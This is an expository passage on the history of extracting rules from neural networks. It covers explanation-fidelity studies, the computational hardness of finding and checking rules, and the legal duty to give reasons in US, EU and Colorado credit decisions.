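Most of these experiments tested whether people understood a description, but someone who uses an extracted tree to understand a network also needs their conclusions to hold for the network. *ReShap* (2026), for example, describes a study in which 50 people saw situations from the video game *Ms. Pac-Man* and a decision tree extracted from a program that had learned to play it. They had to work out which action the tree would choose, and the researchers recorded their accuracy, response time and trust. A participant could get every answer right without knowing what the original program would do. The tree also played better than the program. In Zhou's terms, that made it a success for extraction using a model, but the higher score did not help people understand the program.

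Bastani and colleagues checked both steps. After the participants had answered, the researchers tested whether the correct answers about each description were also true of the random forest. For diabetes, they were true for all four questions the researchers could check with the tree, and for three of the four with the rule list. Four questions are very few, but the method addresses what a hospital wants to know.

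A physician who examined the diabetes tree also found a problem. Among patients over 50 with high cholesterol, the tree linked unrelated diagnoses, such as a fungal nail infection, to low risk. The physician suggested that these patients had recently seen a doctor, who might have advised them on preventing diabetes. Bastani and colleagues confirmed the pattern in both the data and the forest. Like the asthma pattern in the pneumonia data, it could lead a hospital to withhold help from people who needed it.

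How faithful a description has to be before it helps a reader is a separate matter, which Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, investigated with 200 people. Each participant saw curves that a simulated AI had sorted into two classes according to whether they contained a particular peak or valley. Random movements made this feature hard to spot, so a coloured band showed where the AI had supposedly looked. For one group, the band covered the right place exactly. For the others, the researchers shifted it so that only 85%, 70% or 55% of it overlapped with the right place. After 20 practice curves with feedback, the participants predicted the AI's answer for 20 more:

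| Overlap with the right place | Correct predictions | Participants who named the right pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

Guessing would give 50%. At 70% overlap, the explanations had lost most of their value, and reducing the overlap further made no meaningful difference. The gap between 100% and 85% could have been due to chance. These percentages measure the position of a coloured band, so they are not comparable with the fidelity of extracted rules, which is the share of cases on which two models agree.

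Even with a perfect explanation, some participants predicted very well while others barely did better than guessing, so correctness alone did not produce understanding. Participants' ratings of the explanations were related to their success at prediction only in the group with perfect explanations. A reader's satisfaction is therefore weak evidence that an extracted description is faithful. To check this, a researcher has to compare the reader's predictions with the model's answers.

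## The computational limits of rule extraction, 1996 to 2025

Researchers in the 1990s rarely extracted rules that were short and matched the network completely. Better programs could have helped in some cases but not all, because there may be too many candidate rules to search, checking a candidate may take too long, or the complete set of correct rules may be too long for anyone to read. In *Truth will come to light*, Tickle, Andrews and colleagues (1998) called for a consistent theory of extraction, since the field had until recently been a "disparate collection of empirical results".

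### Searching for rules

With n yes-or-no inputs, there are 3^n possible conjunctive rules, because a rule can require each input to be on, require it to be off, or leave it out. The number falls to 2^n if each input can push the output in only one direction, as in Fu's search.

Early programs also limited the number of conditions per rule. There are C(n,i) ways to choose i inputs out of n, and a rule can require each chosen input to be on or off. With at most k conditions, the number of rules is therefore

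Σ_{i=0}^{k} C(n,i) × 2^i

The factor 2^i disappears if each input acts in only one direction. For a limit of four conditions, the numbers are:

| Inputs | All conjunctive rules | One direction per input | At most 4 conditions | At most 4 conditions, one direction per input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 59,049 | 1,024 | 4,521 | 386 |
| 21 | 10.5 billion | 2.1 million | 107,283 | 7,547 |
| 50 | 7.2 × 10^23 | 1.1 × 10^15 | 3,846,601 | 251,176 |

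Limiting the depth of the search makes it manageable, but Craven points out that some networks have valid rules only deep in the search, where each rule has many conditions. The saving from one-directional inputs always applies to a single unit, because each input has one weight, but it may not apply to a whole network with hidden units.

Craven describes how Sethi and Yoo (1994) further reduced the search for a single unit by using the sizes of the weights. If the input with the largest weight cannot switch the unit on by itself, no other single input can, so the program can skip the other one-condition rules. In the worst case, the number of candidate rules then grows in proportion to √(2n/π) × 2^n/n, which is roughly the number of ways to choose half of the inputs. For 21 inputs, this formula gives about 365,000 instead of 2.1 million.

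### When the shortest answer is too long

A more efficient search does not help if the rule set itself is enormous. A threshold unit with 21 inputs, each with a weight of 1, and a threshold term of −10.5 computes the majority function, which is on when at least 11 inputs are on. A conjunctive rule for this unit must require at least 11 inputs to be on, because if it required only ten, the other 11 could all be off, and the unit would be off too.

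When exactly 11 inputs are on, a valid rule covers the case only if it requires those same 11 to be on. Every choice of 11 inputs therefore needs its own rule, and there are C(21,11) = 352,716 choices. Reading all the rules at five seconds each would take about 490 hours. A single m-of-n rule, "at least 11 of these 21 inputs", describes the unit exactly.

A search limited to ten conditions would find no valid rule for this unit. Sethi and Yoo's method could not be much faster in the worst case either, since any program that lists 352,716 rules needs at least that many steps.

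Parity, the odd-number function described earlier, is hard to express with either kind of rule. With 21 inputs, it needs 2^20 = 1,048,576 conjunctive rules. Plain m-of-n rules about the inputs are no better. Such a rule fires when at least m of its n conditions hold. If m is smaller than n, the rule fires when all n conditions hold and still fires after one of the inputs involved is reversed. That reversal changes whether the number of inputs that are on is odd or even, so the rule must be wrong in one of the two cases. The only valid rules are therefore those with m = n, which are conjunctive rules. Alexander and Mozer mention the smallest example of this problem, the function that is on when exactly one of two inputs is on.

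Parity becomes easy to describe again if a rule can combine two m-of-n conditions, as in the earlier example. It can also be described with short rules about hidden units. Suppose hidden unit h1 comes on when at least one input is on, h2 when at least two are, and so on up to h21. The output is then on if h1 is on and h2 is off, or if h3 is on and h4 is off, and so on. A decompositional method could describe this network with 21 m-of-n rules for the hidden units and 11 short rules for the output. A pedagogical method that produced plain rules about the inputs would need more than a million.

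The length of a description therefore depends heavily on the kind of rule a researcher allows. The fuzzy grids described earlier are especially long because they have a rule for every combination of fuzzy sets, however simple the function. But no kind of rule gives every function a short description. There are 2^(2^n) functions of n yes-or-no inputs, so in any language most of them need about 2^n bits to describe, or 2.1 million bits for 21 inputs. The parity network has only 484 weights and thresholds, so its function does have a short description. But a language that allowed arbitrary weighted sums would just reproduce the network, and a researcher needs a language that suits the reader as well as the function.

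### Golea's result and what NP-hard means

Golea, a co-author of Tickle's, presented a theoretical result at a 1996 workshop. Zhou summarises it as showing that extracting rules from a trained network is NP-hard in many cases, and so is extracting rules directly from data. A problem is NP-hard if a method that always solved it quickly would also quickly solve every problem whose solutions can be checked quickly. "Quickly" means in time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Nobody knows a method that always solves an NP-hard problem this quickly.

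This difficulty can arise in a network with one layer of hidden threshold units. Satisfiability is the NP-hard problem of deciding whether some setting of yes-or-no variables makes every clause in a list true, where a clause might be "x1 or x2 or not x3". A hidden unit can represent this clause with weights of 1, 1 and −1 and a threshold term of 0.5, which keep it off only when x1 and x2 are off and x3 is on. A network can have one such unit for each clause and an output, y, that comes on only when all the hidden units are on. If no setting satisfies all the clauses, the output is always off, and the shortest exact description of the network is "y never holds". A program that always found the shortest exact set of conjunctive or m-of-n rules quickly would therefore also solve satisfiability quickly.

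This worst-case result shows that any fast program will fail on some networks, unless NP-hard problems have fast solutions. It doesn't show that the networks people train for heart disease or DNA are among them, because the proof uses networks constructed to encode logic puzzles rather than trained to fit data. A network with 15 yes-or-no inputs also has only 32,768 possible cases, so a computer can try them all.

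Training has similar worst-case limits, yet people train networks successfully. Höffgen, Simon and Van Horn (1994), in *Robust Trainability of Single Neurons*, studied a single threshold unit on problems that no setting of its weights can solve perfectly. They showed that, under a standard assumption in complexity theory, no fast algorithm can guarantee an error within a constant factor of the lowest possible one. The hardness of extraction is therefore only a weak reason to abandon it, though it is a reason to stop expecting guarantees. Golea's result doesn't favour learning rules from data instead, since that is also hard in many cases.

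### Checking a rule

A program can check a conjunctive rule for a single unit by calculating the lowest possible sum, but for a whole network it may have to consider how the hidden units act together. *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks* (Wurm, 2025) analysed this problem for networks of rectified linear units, or ReLUs. These units, which are common in modern networks, output their net input if it is positive and 0 otherwise.

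Wurm proved that deciding whether a rule always holds for a ReLU network is co-NP-complete. A single counterexample refutes a rule and is quick to check, but no known method can quickly confirm every valid rule. The result holds for rules that give a range for each input, rules with weighted sums (like those from NeuroLinear) and m-of-n rules. Allowing m-of-n rules can therefore make a description far shorter without putting the checking problem in a harder complexity class.

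The proof again starts from satisfiability. Wurm builds a ReLU network whose output can reach 1 only if some setting satisfies all the clauses, and considers the rule "if every input is between 0 and 1, the output is below 1". The rule is simple, so the difficulty comes from the network. The proof for Boolean networks, in which every activation is 0 or 1, shows less because Wurm puts the difficult formula into the rule's condition, and the argument works for any network. It doesn't apply to short conjunctive rules, although the clause network above shows that even "y never holds" can be hard to check.

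Wurm's argument also leads to a way to check a rule exactly. A ReLU is either active, passing on its net input, or inactive, with an output of 0. Fixing the state of every ReLU makes the network's output a linear function of its inputs, so linear programming can determine whether a counterexample exists for that combination of states. A program could repeat this for every combination. Ten hidden units have at most 1,024 combinations and 20 have about a million, but 300 have about 2 × 10^90. Many combinations may be impossible for a given network, so the work required depends on how many the program can eliminate together.

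Wurm showed that, for a set of rules, it is co-NP-hard to decide whether any ReLU network could obey them all, and also co-NP-hard to decide whether they leave only one possible output for each input. For conjunctive rules that each predict a class, a program can easily find contradictions by checking each pair of rules for cases that both cover. Inputs that no rule covers are still hard to find. A decision tree has no such inputs because every input reaches a leaf.

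Wurm also proved that a finite set of range, weighted-sum and m-of-n rules can exactly determine a ReLU network's output only if that output is constant. If the output varies, another network can satisfy every rule and still give slightly different values in some small region. This matters for a network that predicts a quantity, such as blood pressure. It is less of a problem for classification because a ReLU network has finitely many linear pieces, so finitely many weighted-sum rules can always describe its classes exactly, though there may be far too many to read.

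### From validity intervals to network verifiers

Thrun's validity interval analysis was already verifying extracted rules in 1995, contrary to Wurm's statement that nobody had tried this before. It closely resembles a technique in today's network verifiers, which are programs that try to prove that a network's output stays within certain limits for every input in some region. For example, an engineer may want to prove that slightly changing the brightness of a camera image cannot change its classification. Such a proof amounts to checking a rule whose condition is that the input lies in the region and whose conclusion is that the output stays within the limits.

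Many verifiers start with a range for each input and use it to calculate a range for every unit, layer by layer. As in Gallant's test, the calculated ranges can be too wide. Suppose x lies between −1 and 1, one ReLU receives x, another receives −x, and the output adds their activations. The output equals the absolute value of x, so it never exceeds 1. But each ReLU, considered separately, ranges from 0 to 1, so the calculation allows outputs up to 2.

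A verifier can solve this by splitting the problem into two cases. If x is at least 0, the second ReLU is off and the output is x, which is at most 1. If x is at most 0, the first ReLU is off and the output is −x, which is also at most 1. Thrun's method would reach a similar conclusion by working backwards from the output.

Unlike validity interval analysis, which can stop without proving a valid rule, a verifier that keeps splitting on the states of ReLUs will eventually settle every question of this kind about a ReLU network, because it ends up with only linear problems to solve. In the worst case, it has to consider every combination of states. It saves time when the ranges already prove the property for a large group of combinations, because it doesn't have to split that group further.

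A verifier normally checks a property that somebody supplies. It could confirm that a network never classifies a patient with certain symptoms as healthy, but it wouldn't find that rule itself, let alone produce a short list of rules for the whole network. In 1996, Craven observed that the extraction methods that worked on the widest range of networks, such as Thrun's, coped worst with large problems. Alexander and Mozer's templates let a program search quickly, but only in networks with sigmoid units, yes-or-no inputs and hidden units that each had a clear meaning.

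### What TREPAN gave up

TREPAN avoided most of this work by not proving anything. Craven designed it assuming that many networks cannot be described both concisely and with perfect fidelity. He calculates that the time to add one test grows at most in proportion to m²n³v², where m is the number of cases at a node, n the number of features and v the largest number of values a feature can take. Doubling the number of features can therefore multiply the time by eight. The number of weights matters only because each query to a larger network takes longer.

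The computation stays this modest only because TREPAN does not allow a feature to appear in two m-of-n tests on the same path. Without that rule, creating an artificial case that passes all the tests on a path could be as hard as solving a satisfiability problem.

The formula gives the computation needed for a tree with a given number of tests, but not the tree's fidelity. For the majority unit, the single test "at least 11 of 21" gives perfect fidelity. A complete tree of 31 single-input tests, the most Craven allowed in the thesis, uses only five inputs in each case. If all combinations of inputs are equally likely, such a tree can agree with the unit in at most 67% of cases. For parity, it agrees in 50%, no better than guessing, because any unread input can reverse the answer. The test "at least 11 of 21" raises this to 59%, but TREPAN cannot then use the same inputs in another m-of-n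 test further down the tree.

Craven looked for a guarantee in learning theory, the mathematical study of how much data and time a learning program needs. In 1993, Bshouty had proved that a program with access to an oracle can efficiently learn any function of yes-or-no inputs that a decision tree can represent. But efficiency was measured relative to the size of the smallest tree that represents the function exactly. For the majority unit, a tree with single-input tests needs at least 705,432 leaves, since each leaf corresponds to a conjunctive rule for "on" or "off". Bshouty's program also produced a circuit of "and" and "or" operations rather than a tree, though Craven thought the circuit might still be readable.

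An algorithm by Auer and others finds the tree with the fewest errors among all trees with a given number of levels, d, so it could find the most faithful tree of a readable size. For n features and m cases, its running time grows in proportion to n^d × m^(d−1) × log m. With 50 features and 1,000 cases, going from two levels to five multiplies the running time by about 10^14. The two-level version was more accurate than C4.5 on only five of 15 data sets, partly because two levels were too few for some problems. TREPAN can grow larger trees because it chooses one test at a time, but the result may not be the best tree of its size. Craven left open under what conditions TREPAN would efficiently reach a given fidelity.

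So TREPAN did not overcome the limit on length. It returned a short description and accepted whatever fidelity that allowed. In the thesis experiments, the loss was moderate:

| Problem | Weights and thresholds in network (average) | Tests in tree | Conditions in tree | Fidelity on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 267 | 10.7 | 24.4 | 96.0% |
| Voting | 673 | 11.5 | 29.7 | 96.8% |
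| Promoters | 2,277 | 11.7 | 105.5 | 89.1% |
| English pronunciation | 2,342 | 26.2 | 68.8 | 91.0% |
| Protein coding | 2,641 | 9.0 | 70.5 | 94.1% |
| Telephone faults | 10,839 | 9.5 | 26.3 | 89.3% |

The telephone figures are for groups of 20 networks, averaging 942 units per group. These were the largest models in the experiments, but their fidelity was slightly higher than that of the much smaller promoter networks. Fidelity was also higher for protein coding than for English pronunciation, although the protein-coding networks were larger. Six problems are too few to establish a trend, but they suggest that the number of weights is a poor guide to how well a short tree can describe a network. The exact method, which checks every combination of ReLU states, would be far more sensitive to size and could be impractical even for a network with a few dozen hidden units.

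## Credit scoring and the legal duty to give reasons, 1974 to 2026

Since the 1970s, US law has required lenders to tell applicants why they were refused a loan, so the black-box objection had legal force in consumer lending. A decision tree that agrees with a network on 95% of cases may be good enough for someone who wants a rough idea of how the network works, but a lender has to explain the refusal of one particular applicant.

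Congress passed the Equal Credit Opportunity Act in 1974. The Act prohibits lenders from discriminating by race, sex, age and several other characteristics, as Hall, Cox and colleagues explain in *A United States Fair Lending Perspective on Machine Learning*. Amendments in 1976 added the duty to give reasons. Regulation B, which implements the Act, requires the lender to state the specific principal reasons for a refusal or other "adverse action", such as closing an account. Telling applicants that they failed to reach the required score is not enough.

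The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency responsible for the regulation, described two purposes of this duty in its circular *Adverse action notification requirements in connection with credit decisions* (2022). The duty discourages discrimination, because lenders know they must explain their decisions, and it helps applicants correct mistakes in their records or improve their chances next time.

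The official interpretation of the regulation, CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, sets no fixed number of reasons but states that more than four are unlikely to help. The reasons must be factors that the lender actually considered or scored, and the lender may not leave out any principal one. But the lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. "Length of residence" is a sufficient reason, and so is "age of automobile", even if the applicant can't see how a car's age relates to repaying a loan. A list of such factors explains much less than the chain of inference that some physicians wanted from a medical program.

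### How a scorecard produces reasons

A scorecard gives points for each answer on an application and adds them up. The lender approves applicants whose total reaches a pass mark. In this invented example the pass mark is 120, and the applicant has 90 points:

| Factor | Applicant | Average of applicants just above the pass mark | Average of all applicants | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment history | 35 | 46 | 52 | 60 |
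| Debt compared with income | 25 | 30 | 36 | 55 |
| Time at address | 10 | 27 | 26 | 30 |
| Bank accounts | 20 | 18 | 17 | 20 |

The CFPB gives two acceptable methods for choosing the reasons. The first compares the applicant with people who scored at or slightly above the pass mark. By this method, the applicant's largest shortfall is 17 points, for time at address. The second compares the applicant with everyone who applied and puts payment history first, also with a shortfall of 17 points. Lenders may use other methods that give substantially similar results. *Comparative Analysis of Machine Learning Credit Risk Model Interpretability*, by McBurnett, Turner and colleagues, describes one of these methods as an industry standard. That method measures the distance from the maximum and puts debt first, at 30 points.

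All three methods select the same three factors, but each ranks a different one highest. The main reason for a refusal therefore depends on the comparison the lender chooses, even when anyone can read the scorecard.

The methods work because the points for one factor don't depend on the applicant's other answers, but in a network with hidden units they can. Suppose a network takes 40 points off the score if the applicant has recently moved house, recently changed jobs, or both. For someone who has done both, changing either answer alone would not raise the score, so a program that tests one factor at a time, as RULENEG does, finds no reason for the lost points. If the network takes off the 40 points only when both answers are yes, changing either one alone restores all 40, so the two factors together seem to account for 80 points.

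The lender could name both factors in either case, but it would need a way to divide their joint effect to rank them against the others. In *Innovation spotlight*, an article on AI models in lending, the CFPB acknowledged that its example methods dated from 1982 and that lenders might be unsure how to apply them to such models.

### Whether the law kept networks out of lending

Researchers regarded explanation as a serious obstacle. *Financial credit-risk evaluation with neural and neurofuzzy systems* (1999) reports that networks performed reasonably well on credit risk, but that their decisions were extremely difficult to explain afterwards. In *Interpretable credit model development via artificial neural networks*, Trinkle and Baldwin (2007) write that networks remained unused because the Act required lenders to explain their decisions, and that this was partly responsible for bad loans.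 They tested whether networks could supply the explanations and concluded that lenders could use them with caution. But they thought this unlikely to happen until there were more robust methods of interpretation, including methods for networks with several hidden layers.

Lenders also had less to gain from neural networks than this account suggests. *A comparison of neural networks and linear scoring models in the credit union environment* (Desai, Crook and Overstreet, 1996) used loan records from three credit unions in the southeastern United States. Networks built for each credit union were better than logistic regression at identifying bad loans, but the two methods did about equally well on good and bad loans combined.

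In *Neural network credit scoring models*, West (2000) compared five kinds of neural network with five other methods on two public data sets, one German and one Australian. Logistic regression and the best network each misclassified about 24% of applicants in the German data and about 13% in the Australian data. Of the 1,000 German applicants, 700 were good payers, so approving everyone would have misclassified 30%.

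Results like these gave lenders little reason to replace their scorecards, even if no law had required explanations. The data sets were small, though, and a large lender could profit from an improvement too slight to show up in 1,000 applications. The Act probably discouraged lenders from using neural networks, but the evidence doesn't support treating it as the only obstacle.

### Card fraud and HNC's reason codes

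Banks were much more willing to use neural networks against card fraud. The San Diego company HNC Software sold a network-based system called Falcon, and by October 2001 HNC's products helped screen 85% of US credit card transactions, according to CU Times' *Major vendor now bids to throw neural net over money launderers* (2001). HNC had applied for a patent on its method in September 1992, according to the priority date in the European version, *Fraud Detection Using Predictive Modelling* (1997).

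In the US version, *Fraud detection using predictive modeling* (1998), Gopinathan, Biafore and colleagues criticise older systems that compared a few items in a bank's database with fixed limits. Those systems missed complex interactions between variables, which a network could learn by itself. This ability was part of the appeal of networks for fraud detection, although it also made them awkward to use for giving reasons to loan applicants.

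The network estimated the probability of fraud, and transactions that scored above a chosen threshold went to a human analyst. Gopinathan and colleagues describe a screen that showed the analyst the score, explanations based on reason codes, and the account's transactions over the past day, week and six months. Another screen listed the customer's phone numbers and the best time to call. The system also monitored its own performance and built a new model when performance fell too far.

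An analyst who suspects fraud can phone the customer and ask, so many false alarms are discovered quickly. A lender that refuses a loan never finds out whether the applicant would have repaid. The law differs too, since Regulation B generally doesn't count declining a single card purchase as adverse action. HNC's reason codes had to help an analyst decide where to look, which is easier than stating the actual reasons for a refusal.

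The company was already working on explanations by July 1990, the US filing date of *A neural network with expert system functionality* (Levey, 1992), which presented a method for explaining the decisions of any trained feedforward network. One way to explain a score is to change each input in turn and run the network again, but *Fast explanations of scored observations*, a later HNC patent, points out that this was too slow for systems that had to process large numbers of cases per hour.

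In *Fast explanations of scored observations*, the inventor Titan (1998) replaced the extra runs with a table prepared in advance. The program divides the past values of each input into ranges and records the expected score for each range. Suppose purchases under $100 had an average fraud score of 50, and those above $2,000 an average of 300. For a new purchase of $2,500, the program looks up the 300 and compares it with the figures for the other inputs. This is fast, but it treats each input separately. If large purchases are suspicious only when they come from a new city, the table averages them with harmless large purchases from the customer's home town, so the program may rank the amount too low.

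FICO, the credit-scoring company that later merged with HNC, compared Falcon's reasons with those from LIME, a newer method that runs slightly altered copies of a case through the network and fits a simple model to the resulting scores. In *Explainable AI in Fraud Detection*, FICO reports that the two methods gave exactly the same top three reasons in only 11% of the high-scoring cases it studied. According to FICO, the lists differ because LIME measures how sensitive the score is to small changes, while FICO's own method relies on historical data. Both lists may be useful to an analyst, but a loan applicant who received them would reasonably ask which one was true.

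### Extracting rules from credit networks

In *Using Neural Network Rule Extraction and Decision Tables for Credit-Risk Evaluation*, Baesens, Setiono and colleagues (2003) tried to make networks usable for lending with three methods described earlier. Neurorule prunes a network and writes rules from what remains, TREPAN grows a tree by querying the network, and NEFCLASS learns fuzzy rules. They applied these methods to the German data and to two larger loan datasets, of about 3,100 and 7,200 applicants, from financial institutions in Belgium, the Netherlands or Luxembourg.

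On the German data, Neurorule's rules classified about 77% of new applicants correctly, close to the pruned network's 78%. TREPAN's tree and NEFCLASS's rules both reached about 74%. These figures are less impressive given that a lender who approved everyone would be right about 70% of the time. Accuracy also weights both kinds of error equally, whereas according to the instructions supplied with the German data, lending to a bad payer is five times as costly as refusing a good one. Across the three data sets, Neurorule and TREPAN compared well with C4.5, and their descriptions were much smaller than its trees. NEFCLASS was generally less accurate.

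One of Neurorule's rules for the smaller Benelux set rejected applicants who wanted cash for more than 12 months, had at most €12.40 in savings and had been customers for no more than three years. A lender could cite four factors for such a refusal (purpose, term, savings and time as a customer), the most that the CFPB considers helpful. All the rules in this set described bad applicants, and everyone else counted as good by default, so every refusal resulted from a matching rule. If applicants had counted as bad by default, some could have been refused for matching no rule, and the lender would have had to work out which unmet conditions to name.

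The researchers then turned the rules into decision tables, which list the possible answers to each condition so that exactly one column applies to each applicant. A loan officer can find the column by working through the conditions in order, and an auditor can see whether any combination of answers is missing or leads to contradictory decisions. Huysmans, Dejaeger and colleagues later found that readers did best with such tables.

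### Whether a rule that imitates the network gives the actual reason

If the lender makes its decisions with the extracted table, the table is the scoring system, and its conditions are the factors actually scored. This is Zhou's rule extraction *using* neural networks. The notice doesn't depend on whether the network would have decided differently.

Giving reasons is harder if the network makes the decision and the rules only explain it. Suppose the network refuses 1,000 applicants and the rules would refuse only 950 of them. The lender cannot give the other 50 a reason for their refusal, because the rules would have approved them.

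The rules can also include the wrong factor while matching the network's decisions every time. Suppose that in a lender's records, everyone who owns a home has a mortgage and nobody else does. The network uses only home ownership, but the extracted tree tests for a mortgage. The tree's fidelity on these records is 100%, yet a notice based on it would list a factor that has no effect on the network. The lender could discover this by changing only the mortgage entry and running the network again. Pruning also helps, because Neurorule cannot use an input in its rules after disconnecting it from the network.

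In a 2022 circular, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau described after-the-fact explanations of a model as approximations. It said lenders must be able to validate their accuracy, and warned that this might not be possible with less interpretable models.

McBurnett and colleagues at the credit bureau Equifax measured how inaccurate such explanations can be. They built a network with 30 inputs to predict serious payment problems, and a logistic regression with the same inputs to explain the network's scores. For people the network scored at 400, the regression's scores ranged from 348 to 563. The two models' lists of reasons differed for 95% of consumers. In one case, the network's main reason was the number of debts in collection, while the regression's was heavy use of bank cards, which was not among the network's top four reasons.

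The 95% figure overstates the disagreement because it counts lists that give the same reasons in a different order. McBurnett and colleagues say that regulations require reasons in order of importance, but the official interpretation of Regulation B requires only the principal reasons. They also present one consumer's two lists as having no reason in common, but one includes "30 days delinquency occurrences" and the other "number of accounts 30 days delinquent", and the consumer would know from either to stop paying late.

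The comparison is also a poor test of rule extraction. The regression appears to have been fitted to consumers' actual payment records rather than the network's answers, so it was not trained to imitate the network. A tree extracted with TREPAN would probably have agreed with the network more often, though it could still have identified the wrong factors.

Equifax's own solution is to restrict its NeuroDecision networks during training so that each input can push the score in only one direction. A program can then calculate directly from the network how many points an applicant loses on each input. McBurnett and colleagues report that unrestricted networks fitted the original data better but predicted worse on data from later periods. Equifax sells the restricted networks, so it has an interest in this result. The restriction doesn't remove interactions, because the size of one input's effect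 can still depend on the other inputs.

Like the weight templates of the 1990s, this approach needs a specially prepared network. Lenders can accept that because they know before building a model that they will have to give reasons. FICO's *Making Interpretable Neural Networks More Explainable* (2025) also makes the move from scorecards to networks conditional on understanding the hidden features and giving at most three or four reasons per score.

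### The law since 2022

In its 2022 circular, the CFPB said that the duty to give reasons applied to every credit decision, whatever the technology. A lender could not excuse itself by saying that its model was too complicated, and it could not use a complex algorithm if that left it unable to give specific and accurate reasons. It also could not simply tick the closest reason on a sample form.

The CFPB withdrew the circular on May 12, 2025, along with a 2023 circular about those sample forms, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance* list. They were among 67 guidance documents withdrawn that day. The SBA Office of Advocacy's *CFPB Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions* (2025) notes that the withdrawal was not necessarily final.

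The withdrawal removed the agency's statement about complex algorithms, but the duty remains because it comes from the Act and Regulation B. The CFPB's *Final Rule* (2026), which took effect on July 21, 2026, amended the regulation on other subjects. It left in place the requirement to give specific reasons and the official interpretation that those reasons must be the factors actually scored.

One of the changes may still make the notices matter more. According to Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026), the rule removed all references to disparate impact, a form of discrimination in which a neutral policy puts one group at a disadvantage. A notice can't replace a test for disparate impact, because a list of four ordinary factors doesn't show how a model treats a whole group. Rouzer's *Trump Administration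 Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (2026) reports that the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers sued over the changes on October 29, 2026.

Colorado has gone further than federal law. According to *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026), from January 1, 2027, banks there will have to disclose when they use AI in decisions that affect customers, show customers all the data the AI used to refuse a loan, and let them correct errors. This will help customers whose records are wrong, but others may receive a long list of data and still not know which items mattered.

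The European Union's AI Act treats systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, except those used to detect financial fraud. US practice in the 1990s drew much the same line between lending and fraud detection. When a high-risk system plays a part in a decision that significantly affects someone, the Act also gives that person a right to an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. An amendment in July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk uses such as credit scoring to December 2, 2027.

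In February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on the case of an Austrian customer who was refused a mobile phone contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit assessment. The court held that European data protection law entitled her to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data, and that a complex formula would not be enough. It suggested that a company could tell people how much the result would have changed if their data had been different. A lender can find this out by running its network again with the altered data, without extracting any rules.

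## Why rule extraction lost momentum around 2000

In 1996, rule extraction was prominent enough to have its own workshop at NIPS, one of the main conferences on neural networks. In a 2023 paper, El Mekkaoui and colleagues describe a decline after the 1990s and suggest that interest in neural networks may have fallen. Researchers in the late 1990s were still publishing steadily, but they complained that their work had less influence than it deserved.

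### How large the decline was

El Mekkaoui and colleagues searched for papers that presented a method for extracting rules from feedforward networks. Their review gives a date and a classification for 88 of the 89 papers they selected. Grouped by period, the figures are:

| Period | Papers | Papers per year | Papers with a method that simplified the network or changed its training | Papers with a pedagogical method |
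|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1988–89 | 2 | 1.0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1990–94 | 20 | 4.0 | 7 | 3 |
| 1995–99 | 18 | 3.6 | 11 | 3 |
| 2000–04 | 14 | 2.8 | 3 | 4 |
| 2005–09 | 9 | 1.8 | 6 | 0 |
| 2010–15 | 3 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
| 2016–21 | 22 | 3.7 | 6 | 11 |

The decline was gradual. Five papers date from 2000 and four from 2001, about as many as in a typical year of the 1990s. Only 14 date from 2002 to 2009, and the low point came between 2010 and 2015.

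These figures probably exaggerate the fall, because the review leaves out fuzzy rules, recurrent networks, other kinds of model, and papers that only applied an existing method. Work on some of these subjects continued. In 2005, for example, Jacobsson described rule extraction from recurrent networks as a field that had been active since the early 1990s.

The review also omits some papers that seem to fit its criteria. A table by Martens, Huysmans and colleagues (2008), in *Rule Extraction from Support Vector Machines*, includes DecText (2000), GEX (2004) and a 2004 method by Rabuñal, which all extract descriptions from neural networks. Adding them would bring the 2000–04 total to 17, almost the same as in the previous five years. The review may have missed papers from the 1990s too, but El Mekkaoui and colleagues used earlier surveys to complete their list, and three of those surveys appeared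 between 1995 and 1998. Output may therefore have stayed steady until about 2004.

### What researchers said at the time

In 1998, Tickle and colleagues were still planning for the field to grow. Most extraction methods had dealt with feedforward networks, and the group showed how the standard classification could also cover recurrent networks and other forms of explanation. In a follow-up review in 2000, members of the group wrote that research had continued unbroken for almost ten years, and asked what it had achieved. They were still looking for a way to tell which problems extraction would handle better than ordinary decision trees. This was a serious gap because the field mainly promised readable models, and decision trees provided those with much less training effort.

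In *Rule Extraction: Where Do We Go from Here?* (1999), Craven and Shavlik wrote that after nearly a decade of active research, rule extraction had not had the impact it should have had, even though the need for readable descriptions of complex models was greater than ever. They thought this could change if researchers paid attention to several commonly overlooked issues.

*The Truth is in There* (Johansson, König and Niklasson, 2004) reports that two of these issues were scalability and generality. Most researchers evaluated fidelity, accuracy and comprehensibility, but often ignored scalability and generality. Craven and Shavlik's definition of scalability covered both running time and readability, because a method that finishes quickly on a large network is of little use if nobody can read the result. They wanted users to be able to trade some fidelity for a simpler description. They also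 wanted "anytime" methods, which a user can interrupt at any moment to get the best description found so far.

Generality meant that a method should not require special training or be limited to a narrow class of networks. Ideally, it should also work on models other than neural networks. According to Martens and colleagues, Craven and Shavlik also considered the availability of software essential to success.

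TREPAN, Craven and Shavlik's own method, did well on most of these points. It worked on almost any model, users could stop it early, and its source code was free to download. The list of neglected issues was therefore also an argument for their own work. But TREPAN had existed since 1996, and three years later Craven and Shavlik were still disappointed with the field's impact, so solving these problems in one program was not enough.

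### Special networks, scale and test data

The complaint about generality is consistent with the papers in the review. Of the 40 from before 2000, 18 presented a method that simplified the network or changed its training, which is of little use for checking a network already in service. Only seven presented a pedagogical method. Between 2000 and 2004, only three of 14 papers presented a method that changed the network or its training, but the field did not become noticeably more influential.

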